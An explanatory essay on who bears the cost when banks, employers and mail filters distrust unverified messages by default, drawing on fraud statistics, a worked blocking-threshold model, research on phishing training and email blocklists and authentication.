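# Who pays when institutions distrust unverified communication by default

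## What default distrust is and why institutions adopt it

Default distrust is the policy of treating a message, sender or applicant as suspect until a check shows otherwise. Mail providers apply it to email from unfamiliar addresses, banks to payments and new accounts, employers to job applications, universities to essays, and public offices to requests for benefits or documents. Institutions adopt it to stop fraud, but it also turns away some genuine people, who tend to bear the consequences themselves.

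In an invented but ordinary case, a two-person joinery changes banks, and the owner emails her customers the new account details. One of them, a property company, owes her £6,000. The clerk who opens the email has been trained to spot invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier to divert a payment. The email has all the signs he learned to look for, because it changes a supplier's bank details in a week when an invoice is due, so he deletes it. The company pays the old account, the bank sends the money back, and the joiner waits five weeks for it while she buys timber on a credit card.

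The clerk was wrong about the joiner's email, but he had reason to worry, because a criminal's email can look much the same. *Paying a bill with new bank details?*, a help page from the payments company Revolut, includes a customer's account of such a fraud. A builder emailed the customer an £8,000 invoice for a new kitchen. Five minutes later, a second email asked for the money to go to another account because the first belonged to the builder's old business. The customer paid and lost the money to a criminal who had been watching the builder's account and had sent the second email.

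Verification is any check that a message, sender or claim is what it purports to be. If the clerk had rung the joiner on a number he already held, that would have been verification. Authentication is narrower. It confirms that a message really comes from the address, domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) or account it names, but not that the sender is honest. In FirstBank's *The Vendor Email That Changed Everything* (2026), a cautionary tale for business customers, the false payment instructions come from the supplier's real address and mention recent invoices, so the email would pass authentication. Hang Seng Bank tells its customers not to trust emailed payment instructions even from a business partner, because a fraudster may have access to the partner's inbox.

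Checks can fail in two ways. A false positive is a genuine message, payment, text or person that a checker treats as fraudulent or machine-made, as the clerk did with the joiner's email. Missed fraud is a fraudulent case that a checker lets through, like the builder's second email. Much verification consists of asking for a credential, which is a record from an accepted body that attests something about its holder. Examples include degree certificates, trade licences, passports and entries in a charity register.

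### The loss of the old cues

Readers used to catch many fake messages by their poor writing. CISA (2021), the US government's cyber security agency, listed misspelling and poor grammar among the signs of phishing, the practice of tricking people by message into giving up passwords, money or data. In its more recent advice, *Recognize and Report Phishing*, CISA says poor grammar "used to be" a common sign, but emails written with AI may now be perfect.

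Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now let criminals who could never have passed for native speakers produce fluent prose in most major languages. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that these tools "can correct for human errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs". It mentioned translation in particular, which helps foreign criminals who target Americans. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already predicted that everyone, whatever their grasp of security, would find it difficult to judge whether an email or a password reset request was genuine.

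Voices and faces can now be faked too. The FBI says criminals generate short audio clips in the voice of a relative who seems to be in a crisis and need money at once, and that they have used cloned voices to get into the bank accounts of the people they imitate. They also generate driving licences and official credentials, and appear on live video calls as company executives or police officers. In 2026 the FBI reported that scammers were using AI-generated videos and spoofed websites to impersonate its own complaints staff, and that their targets included earlier fraud victims. The FBI's advice in 2024 was partly to listen closely to a caller's tone and look for distorted hands in pictures, but these checks quickly become less reliable as new models make fewer of those mistakes.

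Some signs of a fraudulent message remain, and CISA now points readers to urgent or emotional language, requests for personal and financial information, shortened links and slightly wrong addresses. But honest messages have some of these features too. A reminder about an overdue invoice is urgent and concerns money, and an appeal for flood victims is emotional.

The text of a message is now weaker evidence than it was, so checkers rely more on other evidence, such as whether the sender has written before, whether the address has a history, and whether a register lists the name. Large, long-established organisations have plenty of this evidence, while new or small senders have little, however honest they are. This is the main reason the loss of the old cues affects some senders more than others.

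### What the official figures measure

The most detailed official loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) put total reported losses at $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The category closest to the joiner's case is business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate an email account, a phone number or even a virtual meeting to get funds transferred.

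| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Complaints of any type that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise that mentions AI | 135 | $30 million |

Business email compromise cost about $123,000 per complaint. Only about 1% of those losses involved an acknowledged AI element, and investment scams accounted for about 71% of all AI-related losses.

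The last two rows depend on the FBI's "AI related" label, which it applies when the information in a complaint contains a reference to artificial intelligence. A victim who received a flawless email and never wondered who wrote it will not mention AI, and the bureau notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The label could also overcount, since a bogus scheme that advertised an AI trading program would presumably qualify. This was the first edition to count such losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no trend to examine. The figures clearly show that diverted payments are expensive, but not how much more expensive AI has made them.

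British figures have a similar gap. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) covers the review the agency published on 3 November 2026. It reports that the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in a year and rated 80 as nationally significant, and that malicious cyber activity of every kind costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack and that phishing was the most common type. The figure nearest to the joiner's situation is older. RBS's *Why are call-backs so important in fighting fraud*, citing banking industry data, reports that British businesses lost £83.3 million in 2023 to scams that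 included redirected invoices and business email compromise.

Britain's NCSC gives no figure for losses from AI, but in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) it considers AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and unlikely to change their goals. On 24 November it announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. That warning concerns software agents that break into computer systems. It bears indirectly on fake messages, because a break-in is one way to gain access to a genuine mailbox and send a convincing payment request from it.

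### Block, delay or demand proof

An institution that distrusts a message can block it, delay it, or demand proof from the sender. Blocking means refusing or discarding the message. Delaying means holding the message or the payment until someone has checked.

Blocking takes the least effort for the institution and is often the worst response for a genuine sender. CISA advises anyone who suspects phishing to delete the message and not to reply. This is sound when the sender is a criminal, since a reply confirms that somebody reads the address. But a genuine sender gets no notice, and so doesn't know there is anything to correct. The joiner assumed that her customer had updated its records. A job applicant whose email goes to a spam folder will probably conclude that the employer wasn't interested. These people lose the opportunity and may never find out why.

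Verifying an invoice can delay payment, which is hardest on suppliers with little cash in reserve. Lloyds Bank's *Invoice scams* tells businesses always to call the person they mean to pay, and never to use a phone number from the email or invoice, because a fraudster can put his own number there. The call takes five minutes if the clerk has the supplier's number on file. If the supplier is new and her only number is the one on the invoice, the clerk has to find another way to reach her before paying. A company with an overdraft facility barely notices a two-week wait, but a sole trader may miss her rent.

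An institution that demands proof makes the sender do the work. Callnovo, a company that provides services to businesses abroad, adopted a strict version of this after a criminal nearly diverted a client's monthly payment. The client's bank rejected the transfer only because the account details didn't match. By its own account, Callnovo found no breach on its side and traced the compromise to the client's systems, yet it now requires a video call for every change of bank details. A video call is a mild demand. Other institutions require a passport scan, a bank statement, a utility bill or a live photograph of the applicant's face, which takes time and means giving up some privacy. For anyone who can't produce the required item, the demand works as a block.

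A genuine request for proof can look like the fraud it is meant to prevent, because CISA lists requests for personal and financial information as a sign of phishing. A careful applicant who gets an unexpected email asking for a passport scan has good reason to ignore it, and the institution may then take the silence as a sign of guilt.

Institutions may also combine the three responses. A bank may hold a payment, ask for documents, and then refuse the payment if it finds the documents inadequate. Much of the effect on the person involved depends on whether anyone explains the decision and whether someone has the authority to reverse it.

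### Who looks unusual to a checker

Four groups have particular reason to fear false positives. This conclusion is based on how checks work and needs to be tested against measured error rates.

Small vendors leave customers few records to check. They may invoice a given customer twice a year, write from a free webmail address and have no website where a clerk could look up a phone number. The owner often also keeps the books and answers the phone, so no one else can confirm what the owner wrote. When such a firm changes its bank, that change is a large part of what the customer knows about it. Criminals also impersonate these firms, and Revolut names builders, solicitors and small business owners as typical suppliers whose accounts they take over.

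Charities ask strangers for money, often urgently and with distressing pictures, and fake charities do the same. The FBI has warned that criminals generate images of disasters and conflicts to attract donations. It defines charity fraud partly by its timing, shortly after a disaster, when genuine relief organisations also make their appeals. Charities that work abroad face a further difficulty because they send money to places where a bank can check little about the recipient. Reported losses are small compared with those from other frauds. The FBI counted 662 complaints of charity fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.9 million.

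Under the old cues for phishing, an unidiomatic sentence or a wrong article could make a non-native writer's genuine email look suspect. The official advice has changed, but people who learned the old rule may still follow it. If the writer uses a translation program or a language model to remove the mistakes, the prose becomes smooth and slightly impersonal, and readers on the lookout for machine-made text may distrust that instead.

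The fourth group is people without formal credentials or documents, such as self-taught programmers, carers with no employment record, refugees who left their papers behind, and tenants whose names aren't on any utility bill. Most identity and qualification checks compare a claim with a record, so people with no record fail just as an impostor would. Forgery makes their position worse, because a checker who knows how easily AI produces a fake driving licence will want a second document, and then perhaps a database entry behind both.

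The groups overlap. A plasterer who arrived in the country last year, invoices from a webmail address and writes in his second language belongs to at least two of them, and to a third if he has a foreign trade certificate that nobody recognises.

### Why the policy can be reasonable

Default distrust still makes sense, because missed fraud also has victims, often the same kinds of people whom distrust harms. In the Revolut story, the customer lost £8,000 and the builder went unpaid for a finished kitchen. Americans over 60 reported $7.7 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2025, an average of $38,500 per complaint, and many of them will have no working years left to earn it back. Employers face a different danger. According to the FBI, applicants who use spoofed voices in online interviews generally seem to be after access to private computer networks, so a single bad hire could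 expose every customer's data.

Institutions also verify requests because a fraudulent payment is harder to undo than a delay. Lloyds Bank warns that businesses find it very hard to recover money lost to an invoice scam, whereas a payment held for a day arrives a day late. Since a call to check takes five minutes and the average loss is $123,000, even a small chance of fraud justifies the call. Honest suppliers benefit too, because the habit makes it harder for criminals to use their names.

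That argument is strong for phone calls. It gives much less support to deleting a message without replying, or to asking for a document that some honest people don't have, though both are also forms of default distrust. CISA tells the public that a message that looks suspicious is "probably phishing", but whether that is true depends on how common fraud is among the messages that look suspicious to a particular reader.

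Clerks also have an incentive to distrust messages they can't verify. A clerk who pays a fraudster has to explain himself to his manager, but he won't have to explain deleting the joiner's genuine email, because only the joiner knows it was genuine and she doesn't know he deleted it.

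## How error rates and costs decide who is wrongly blocked

Suppose a company's mail filter handles 10,100 messages in a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. The filter catches 95 of those. Of the 10,000 genuine messages, 9,000 come from senders with a long history of ordinary mail, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 90 messages. The other 1,000 come from newcomers, whose mail is harder to tell from fraud, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of them, or 100 messages. These numbers are illustrative.

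Two thirds of the messages this filter blocks are genuine (190 of 285), even though it does well by the usual measures, catching 95% of the fraud and handling 98% of all messages correctly. Newcomers send a tenth of the genuine mail, but their messages make up 53% of those wrongly blocked.

The filter blocks only 1.9% of genuine messages (its false positive rate), but 67% of the messages it blocks are genuine. Genuine messages outnumber fraudulent ones by 100 to one, so a small error rate on genuine mail produces more blocks than a high success rate on fraud. The share of blocked messages that are genuine therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are fraudulent. The table keeps the filter and the 10,000 genuine messages the same and changes only the amount of fraud.

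| Fraudulent messages per 10,000 genuine | Fraud caught | Genuine messages blocked | Genuine share of all blocked messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 190 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 190 | 67% |
| 200 | 190 | 190 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 190 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |

CISA's advice that a suspicious-looking message is "probably phishing" would be true of the mail this filter blocks only if more than about 2% of all the mail were fraudulent. Someone who handles only emailed requests to change bank details may see so much fraud that most of the messages he blocks are fraudulent. If he applies the same suspicion to job applications or general enquiries, most of the people he turns away will be honest.

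### The threshold and who bears the costs

A filter can be worth having even if most of the messages it blocks are genuine, because the two kinds of error don't cost the same. Suppose each missed fraud loses £450 and each blocked genuine message does £50 of harm. In the first example, the filter prevents £42,750 of fraud and does £9,500 of harm. With only ten fraudulent messages, it prevents £4,275 of fraud and does the same £9,500 of harm, so people would be better off overall without it. The filter breaks even at about 22 fraudulent messages per 10,000 genuine ones.

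The same reasoning applies to a single message and gives the threshold, the level of suspicion at which a system or person should block. Let p be the probability that the message is fraudulent. Letting it through has an expected loss of pM. Blocking it has an expected harm of (1 − p)B, since a block does harm only if the message is genuine. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

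p > B / (B + M)

With B at £50 and M at £450, the threshold is 50/500, or 10%.

This calculation counts every cost, whoever pays it. An institution normally counts its own. Let r be the share of the fraud loss that the institution bears, and s the share of the harm from a wrongful block. The institution then does best for itself by blocking when:

p > sB / (sB + rM)

If the institution bears both costs in full, r and s are both 1 and the threshold is still 10%. If it bears all of the fraud loss but only a tenth of the harm from wrongful blocks, and the blocked person bears the rest, then sB is £5 and the threshold falls to 5/455, or about 1.1%.

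A message with a 5% chance of being fraudulent falls between the two thresholds. Letting it through has an expected loss of £22.50 and blocking it has an expected harm of £47.50, so letting it through is better overall. But the institution bears only £4.75 of that harm, so it blocks the message, even if nobody there is careless or hostile. The clerk who deleted the joiner's email in the earlier example bore none of the harm from her five-week wait, so his s was close to zero, and at zero any doubt is enough to justify a block.

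An institution that bears little of the fraud loss lets too many fraudulent payments through. If it bears a tenth of the fraud loss (r = 0.1) and all the harm from wrongful blocks (s = 1), its threshold for blocking rises to 50/95, or 53%. It will let through a payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent, because its share of the expected loss is only £18, while the expected harm of blocking is £30. The full expected loss is £180. A rule that makes banks refund fraud victims raises r and corrects this, but if s stays low, the same rule pushes banks to block too many payments.

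Only the ratio of s to r matters, so an institution that bears a tenth of both costs has the same 10% threshold as one that bears all of both. The ratio varies by institution. A shop that refuses a good customer bears some of B because it loses the sale and perhaps the customer. A public office that wrongly turns away a claimant loses no business, because the claimant has nowhere else to go.

B also depends on how the institution responds when it suspects fraud. If a phone call costs everyone involved £5 in total, the threshold for calling is 5/455, again about 1.1%, but this time including everyone's costs. A 2% chance of fraud can therefore justify calling the supplier, but not deleting her email.

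Early spam researchers thought that wrongly blocking a message was the worse error. In *Spam Filter Analysis* (2004), Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen argued that "it is much worse to falsely reject a legitimate message" than to accept spam. They tested filters on simulated email traffic and ranked them by a score that squares the false positive rate but not the share of missed spam, so doubling the false positive rate roughly quadruples its effect on the score. This weighting made sense when missed spam was a nuisance, and they cited an estimate that spam cost the average user about €30 a year. A diverted invoice can cost thousands, so a fraud filter can reasonably be stricter than a spam filter, but being wrongly blocked is no less harmful to a genuine sender than it was then.

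### Why newcomers suffer more of the errors

The filter in the example can block newcomers ten times as often as established senders without any rule against newcomers. Suppose that ten of the 100 fraudulent messages come from hijacked accounts of established senders and the other 90 from unfamiliar addresses. Based on the sender alone, a message from an established sender has about a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, and one from an unfamiliar address has about an 8% chance (90 out of 1,090). Two identical emails then arrive asking for urgent payment, a feature that is, say, five times as common in fraudulent messages as in genuine ones. The chance of fraud rises to about 0.6% for the established sender and 31% for the newcomer. With a 10% threshold, the filter delivers the established sender's email and blocks the newcomer's.

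At a 1.1% threshold, the urgent wording makes no difference to the newcomer, because 8% is already above it. The filter blocks all 1,090 messages from unfamiliar addresses, which prevents £40,500 of fraud and does £50,000 of harm to genuine newcomers. The institution bears only £5,000 of that harm, so it gains much more than it loses. This is the strictest form of default distrust, and it resembles a whitelist, a filter that accepts mail only from listed senders and asks unknown senders to confirm themselves. Garcia and colleagues noted that a whitelist stops almost all spam but has a very high false positive rate among unknown legitimate senders.

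Economists call the use of group averages to judge individuals statistical discrimination, and trace the idea to Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973). In Phelps's model, an employer can't observe an applicant's ability and has only an imperfect test score. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average of the applicant's score and her group's average, and the less reliable the test, the more weight the group average gets. If an applicant scores 80 and her group averages 60, a test that deserves 90% of the weight gives an estimate of 78. A test that deserves only half the weight gives an estimate of 70 for the same score. A thin record has the same effect as an unreliable test, so the less a bank or an employer knows about someone, the more it relies on the average for people with similarly thin records.

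Arrow added that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect little from a group, its members gain less by training, so fewer of them train. Filters can have a similar effect. A new business whose emails go unread gets no replies, and without replies it struggles to build the sending history that would get its emails delivered.

Unusual patterns also cause errors. A naive Bayesian filter, one of the types that Garcia and colleagues tested, learns from messages already sorted into spam and genuine mail. If a word appears 40 times in 1,000 spam messages and 10 times in 1,000 genuine ones, the filter gives it a spam probability of 80%, then combines the scores of the most telling words in each message. The scores depend on whose genuine mail the filter learned from, so if that mail included few charity appeals, a charity's ordinary vocabulary looks like a fraudster's. Garcia and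 colleagues also modelled mailing lists separately because lists send the same text to many people, as spammers do, and so may confuse filters. A small charity's newsletter has the same problem.

### Whether a wrongful block is a wrong

So far B has been a sum of money. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that disbelief can also wrong a person. She calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Despite the evidence in his favour, a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, because it will not take his word against a white woman's. Fricker argues that, besides any other harm it does him, such a jury wrongs the speaker as a knower, a person capable of passing on knowledge.

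Most wrongful blocks aren't testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it. She excludes innocent mistakes about someone's credibility, and she thinks prejudice involves a blameworthy resistance to evidence. The clerk who deleted the joiner's email didn't have a low opinion of joiners. It would be different if he accepted a clumsy email from an English plasterer and deleted an equally clumsy one from a Polish plasterer, or if he still refused to pay after the Polish plasterer offered a phone number, last year's paid invoices and a visit to the site.

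Software fits the definition even less well, because a filter holds no opinion of anyone. But if its owners learn that it blocks newcomers ten times as often as other senders, and leave it alone because newcomers rarely complain, the natural objection is that this is unfair. Honest strangers have their messages blocked to protect other people, and nobody has told them or given them a way to contest the decision and have it reversed.

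An institution can defend a check by arguing that nobody is entitled to a stranger's trust. This is a good defence when the check applies to everyone. A company that rings every supplier who changes bank details passes no judgement on any of them. The defence is weaker when the check falls only on people with foreign names or short histories, and weaker still when they can't pass it however honest they are. If a wrongful block wrongs people by judging them unfairly, it also matters that the institution explains and corrects it, even when the sum at stake is small.

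### The ordinary habit of believing people

Default distrust reverses how people normally treat each other. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspect deception. In a typical experiment, people hear statements, half of them lies, and judge whether each one is honest. They do only slightly better than chance overall because they believe most statements, which makes them good at recognizing truths but bad at catching lies.

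Listeners' overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements they hear are lies. A listener who believes 70% of truths and catches 40% of lies will be right 55% of the time when half the statements are lies. If only one statement in 100 is a lie, the same listener will be right about 70% of the time. Levine defends the habit of belief because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct and makes cooperation possible, even though it means occasionally being deceived.

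The case for trusting messages by default depends on how many of them are honest, and strangers' messages about money are much less likely to be honest than conversations with friends. *Enhancing Trust in the Social Security Administration* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2022) found that 93% of a sample balanced to match the US population had been the target of at least one kind of imposter fraud, though only 6% had lost money to one.

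People also become more suspicious when they are asked to judge accuracy. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but were slightly better at doubting false news than at trusting true news. This is consistent with Levine, because an experimenter who asks whether a headline is accurate has already given people a reason to be suspicious. An employer who tells staff to examine every email for fraud does the same.

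Levine and his colleagues also found that people usually discover lies through outside evidence, such as documents and other people's accounts, rather than by studying the liar. This suggests that staff should check doubtful messages with someone, but people in experiments rarely do. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants judged about three in four emails correctly, but chose to seek more information for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones.

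### Whether training improves judgement or only raises suspicion

People trained to spot fraud may catch more of it because they have become better at telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones, or because they call more messages fraudulent. Psychologists separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, which places every message on a scale of apparent honesty. Genuine messages rank higher on average, but the two groups overlap a good deal. Discrimination is the distance between the groups. Response bias is the tendency to answer one way or the other, and it depends largely on where on the scale a person draws the line between genuine and fraudulent. Moving the line to catch more fraud also rejects more genuine messages, so only better discrimination can reduce both errors at once.

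Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, ran two phishing experiments and found that people behaved cautiously but still missed attacks because their ability to detect them was limited. The worse the consequences they expected, the less willing they were to treat an email as legitimate. This fits the threshold formula, in which a larger M lowers the threshold. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, calculated that improving where people set the threshold offers a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. Whether that holds for everyone depends on whose costs the calculation includes.

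Ordinary fraud advice can make people suspect more genuine messages as well as more scams. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Kenya, reported in *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,000 people each judged 12 text messages. Eight were scams and four were genuine messages from banks and telephone companies. After the first six, a random half of the participants spent about a minute on the tips that such companies usually give, which warn of spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for private information. In the last six messages, people who had not seen the tips correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised accuracy on scams by eight percentage points and lowered it on genuine messages by nine. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became more confident.

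Given these two numbers, if a missed scam does as much harm as a rejected genuine message, the tips reduce total harm only for someone who gets more scams than genuine messages. If a missed scam does nine times as much harm, as in the example above, the tips help once scams make up more than about 11% of messages. The researchers chose messages that were hard to classify, so the tips may do less damage to everyday mail. On the easier messages, the tips helped people catch more scams without affecting how they judged genuine ones.

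Among the genuine messages, the tips increased distrust only of the two that contained a warning sign, such as a shortened link. Banks could avoid this by leaving such signs out of their messages, but a sole trader can't avoid being an unknown sender to customers who don't have her number. The tips improved overall accuracy only for people with more education or more experience of digital finance, while others became warier without becoming more accurate.

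Other training has done better. DeLiema and colleagues gave some participants written advice followed by eight realistic emails and websites, five genuine and three fraudulent, and told them after each answer whether they were right and why. Another group got only the written advice, and two control groups got no fraud training. In a test with new messages, half of them genuine, the interactive training improved recognition of both genuine and fraudulent messages, though it helped more with the fraudulent ones. In a separate sample tested after a median of 19 days, the gain in catching fraud had shrunk, but the gain in recognising genuine messages had largely lasted. The written advice alone had a smaller but still significant effect. The interactive training most likely did better than the training in Kenya because people practised recognising genuine messages and learned when they had been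 too suspicious, though the two studies also differed in country, messages and participants.

*ShieldUp!* (2025) reports a trial in India, with 3,000 participants, of a phone game that simulates scams and explains the tricks in them. One group played the game for about 15 minutes, another watched awareness videos, and a third played an unrelated game. The scam game made people better at identifying scams, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Both the game and the videos also made people warier of genuine offers such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off after 21 days. The trial's design diagram shows that the researchers contacted only the two trained groups again, so the later comparison is weaker than the first. Even temporary wariness matters if employers repeat the training every few months.

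Workplace phishing training has often had little effect. In an eight-month randomised trial, researchers sent 10 simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that training reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%. TD Magazine's *Cybersecurity Training Proves Ineffective* (2026) adds that recently completing the mandatory training made no significant difference. Some approaches look more promising. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a 2026 review of earlier trials, lists an experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2017) in which 7.5% of people with mindfulness training responded to a fake request for university passwords, against 13.4% of those who had learned rules. But an employer who tests staff only with fake emails measures how much fraud they miss and doesn't find out how many genuine emails they delete.

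Efforts to counter misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts that contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in true claims, and many lowered belief in false ones. Hong Kong showed no significant effects. In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.11. At those rates, people who see more than about three true claims for every false one would lose more belief in true claims overall than in false ones. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

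Reviews of many experiments disagree about whether such training generally sharpens judgement:

- Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two popular games and found that, when the true and fake items were comparable, players merely called more of everything false.
- Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found better discrimination with no increase in general scepticism.
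- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found the opposite, a stricter line and no better discrimination. Only paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without moving the line.

The reviews may disagree partly because they covered different kinds of training and partly because of how the tests were designed. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that the way researchers design a study can produce added scepticism, for instance when it contains more false items than true ones. The Kenyan test had twice as many scams as genuine messages, but people with and without the tips saw the same mixture, so the mixture alone can't account for the difference between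 them. The evidence is strongest against short lists of warning signs, and more favourable to practice with feedback on genuine and fraudulent examples.

### The same people are also fraud's victims

A defender of default distrust can object that strictness protects the groups who suffer most from wrongful blocks, because they also suffer most from fraud. There is evidence for the premise. Wood, Liu and colleagues found that consumers with less education, and those who saw large benefits in an offer, were at greater risk from mass-marketing scams. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) notes that people who fall for scams that offer hope, such as fake jobs, may be unemployed or short of money.

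The objection is a good reason to count fraud losses in full, which the formula already does. With r and s both at 1, the threshold is 10%. Lowering it to 1.1% requires ignoring nine tenths of the harm from wrongful blocks, and the 10% threshold already accounts for everything fraud victims would gain from the lower one.

Poverty also makes both fraud and wrongful blocks more harmful. Losing £450 does more damage to someone with no savings, and so does missing a genuine job offer or waiting five weeks for an invoice. If both M and B double, the threshold stays at 10%. A group's higher losses justify a lower threshold only if M rises by a larger proportion than B, and an institution would have to measure both to know.

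It also matters whose message the institution is judging. Because refugees often lose money to scams, a bank has reason to protect their accounts from suspicious payments. But those losses are not evidence that a refugee's own application is fraudulent, and rejecting the application doesn't protect the applicant.

People who have to judge messages for themselves risk both being scammed and missing real messages. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), students said they sometimes had to deal with unknown senders to get important information, which exposed them to scammers. One was getting so many scam messages that they felt like reporting every message as junk, and added, "But in that case I'm losing the authentic messages."

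## Email, phone and web filters that block genuine senders

Software screens most messages before any person sees them. When the joiner in the first example changed banks, she emailed all her customers. The property company's clerk saw her email before he deleted it, but suppose another customer, a homeowner with a personal Gmail account, never saw it.

A mail provider typically weighs five things before it delivers an email: the sending server's address, whether the sender's domain passes authentication, the domain's past record, the content of the message, and how people have treated the sender's earlier mail. An honest small business can fail on any of the five. Providers weight them differently and keep the details private, partly so that spammers can't learn them.

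If the homeowner's provider rejects the joiner's email, she usually gets an automatic bounce message with an error code, but if the provider puts it in the spam folder, she gets no notice. Validity, a company that serves email marketers, also counts "missing" mail in its *2026 Benchmark Report* (2026), meaning mail that the provider has delayed or blocked so that it reaches neither the inbox nor the spam folder.

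### The address of the sending server

A receiving server sees the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, before it sees any of the message. Many servers check the address against a blocklist, a published list of addresses that have sent spam or taken part in attacks. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched 190 million bounce messages that a large Chinese mail company had received over 15 months. They found 307,244 domains that used blocklists to refuse mail, including 53 of the 100 domains that received the most mail. More than 90% relied on lists from one organisation, Spamhaus, so a single wrong entry there can stop a sender from reaching many people.

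Blocklist operators catch spammers largely with spam traps, which are unused email addresses that ordinary senders should have no reason to write to. Some operators turn abandoned addresses into traps, so a charity that emails a supporter who gave up his address years ago can look like a spammer with a stolen list. One operator, Uceprotect, also lists whole networks, including innocent senders who share a network with a spammer.

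The joiner's web hosting company sends mail for many small customers from the same address, so if one of them sends spam, the resulting blocklist entry stops her mail too. She may also have trouble getting the entry removed. Most of the 29 operators that Li and colleagues reviewed delete entries automatically after a while and accept requests for earlier removal, typically with proof of ownership and an explanation. But one accepts requests only from the blocked address itself, and a hosting company's customers can't send one because they don't control the server. Three operators charge for early removal, as much as $500. Few mail servers rely on the harshest operators, though, and only about 1% of the domains used Uceprotect, one of the three that charge.

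Internet providers also reuse the addresses they give to homes and phones. Several customers may share an address at once, or an address may pass from one customer to the next, so a blocklist entry caused by one customer can affect another. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, checked 151 public blocklists over 83 days. About 60% listed at least one shared address, and about 53% listed at least one from a range whose addresses were reassigned daily. In the worst cases, an entry could affect 78 legitimate users, and entries lasted 44 days.

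Most cases were much milder. The researchers detected only two users for 68.5% of the shared addresses. Shared addresses stayed on the lists for ten days on average, and addresses that changed hands stayed for three. The 60% includes any list with at least one shared address, and shared addresses made up only about 1.4% of the 2.2 million listed addresses the researchers saw.

The study undercounts reused addresses, however. It detects people sharing an address only if at least two of them are using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, at the same time, and it detects daily address changes only where volunteers host a measuring device, mostly in Europe and North America. The longer observation period was 44 days, so some entries may have lasted longer than that. The study covered many kinds of security lists, but those with the most reused addresses dealt mainly with spam and general reputation.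 Of 65 network operators who answered a survey, 59% used blocklists to block traffic with no second check.

### What authentication proves

Suppose the hosting company's address is clean. The provider then checks whether the email really comes from the joiner's domain. The basic mail protocol dates from 1982 and does nothing to stop a server putting any name it likes in the From line, so engineers have added three mechanisms since:

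- Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the message came from one of them.
- Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) builds on both. It requires the domain that SPF or DKIM confirmed to match the one in the From line, and lets the owner tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

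Like any authentication, these checks verify where a message comes from, not whether the sender is honest. A criminal who registers a domain one letter different from the joiner's can therefore authenticate it as easily as she can authenticate hers, and perhaps more easily because he does it more often.

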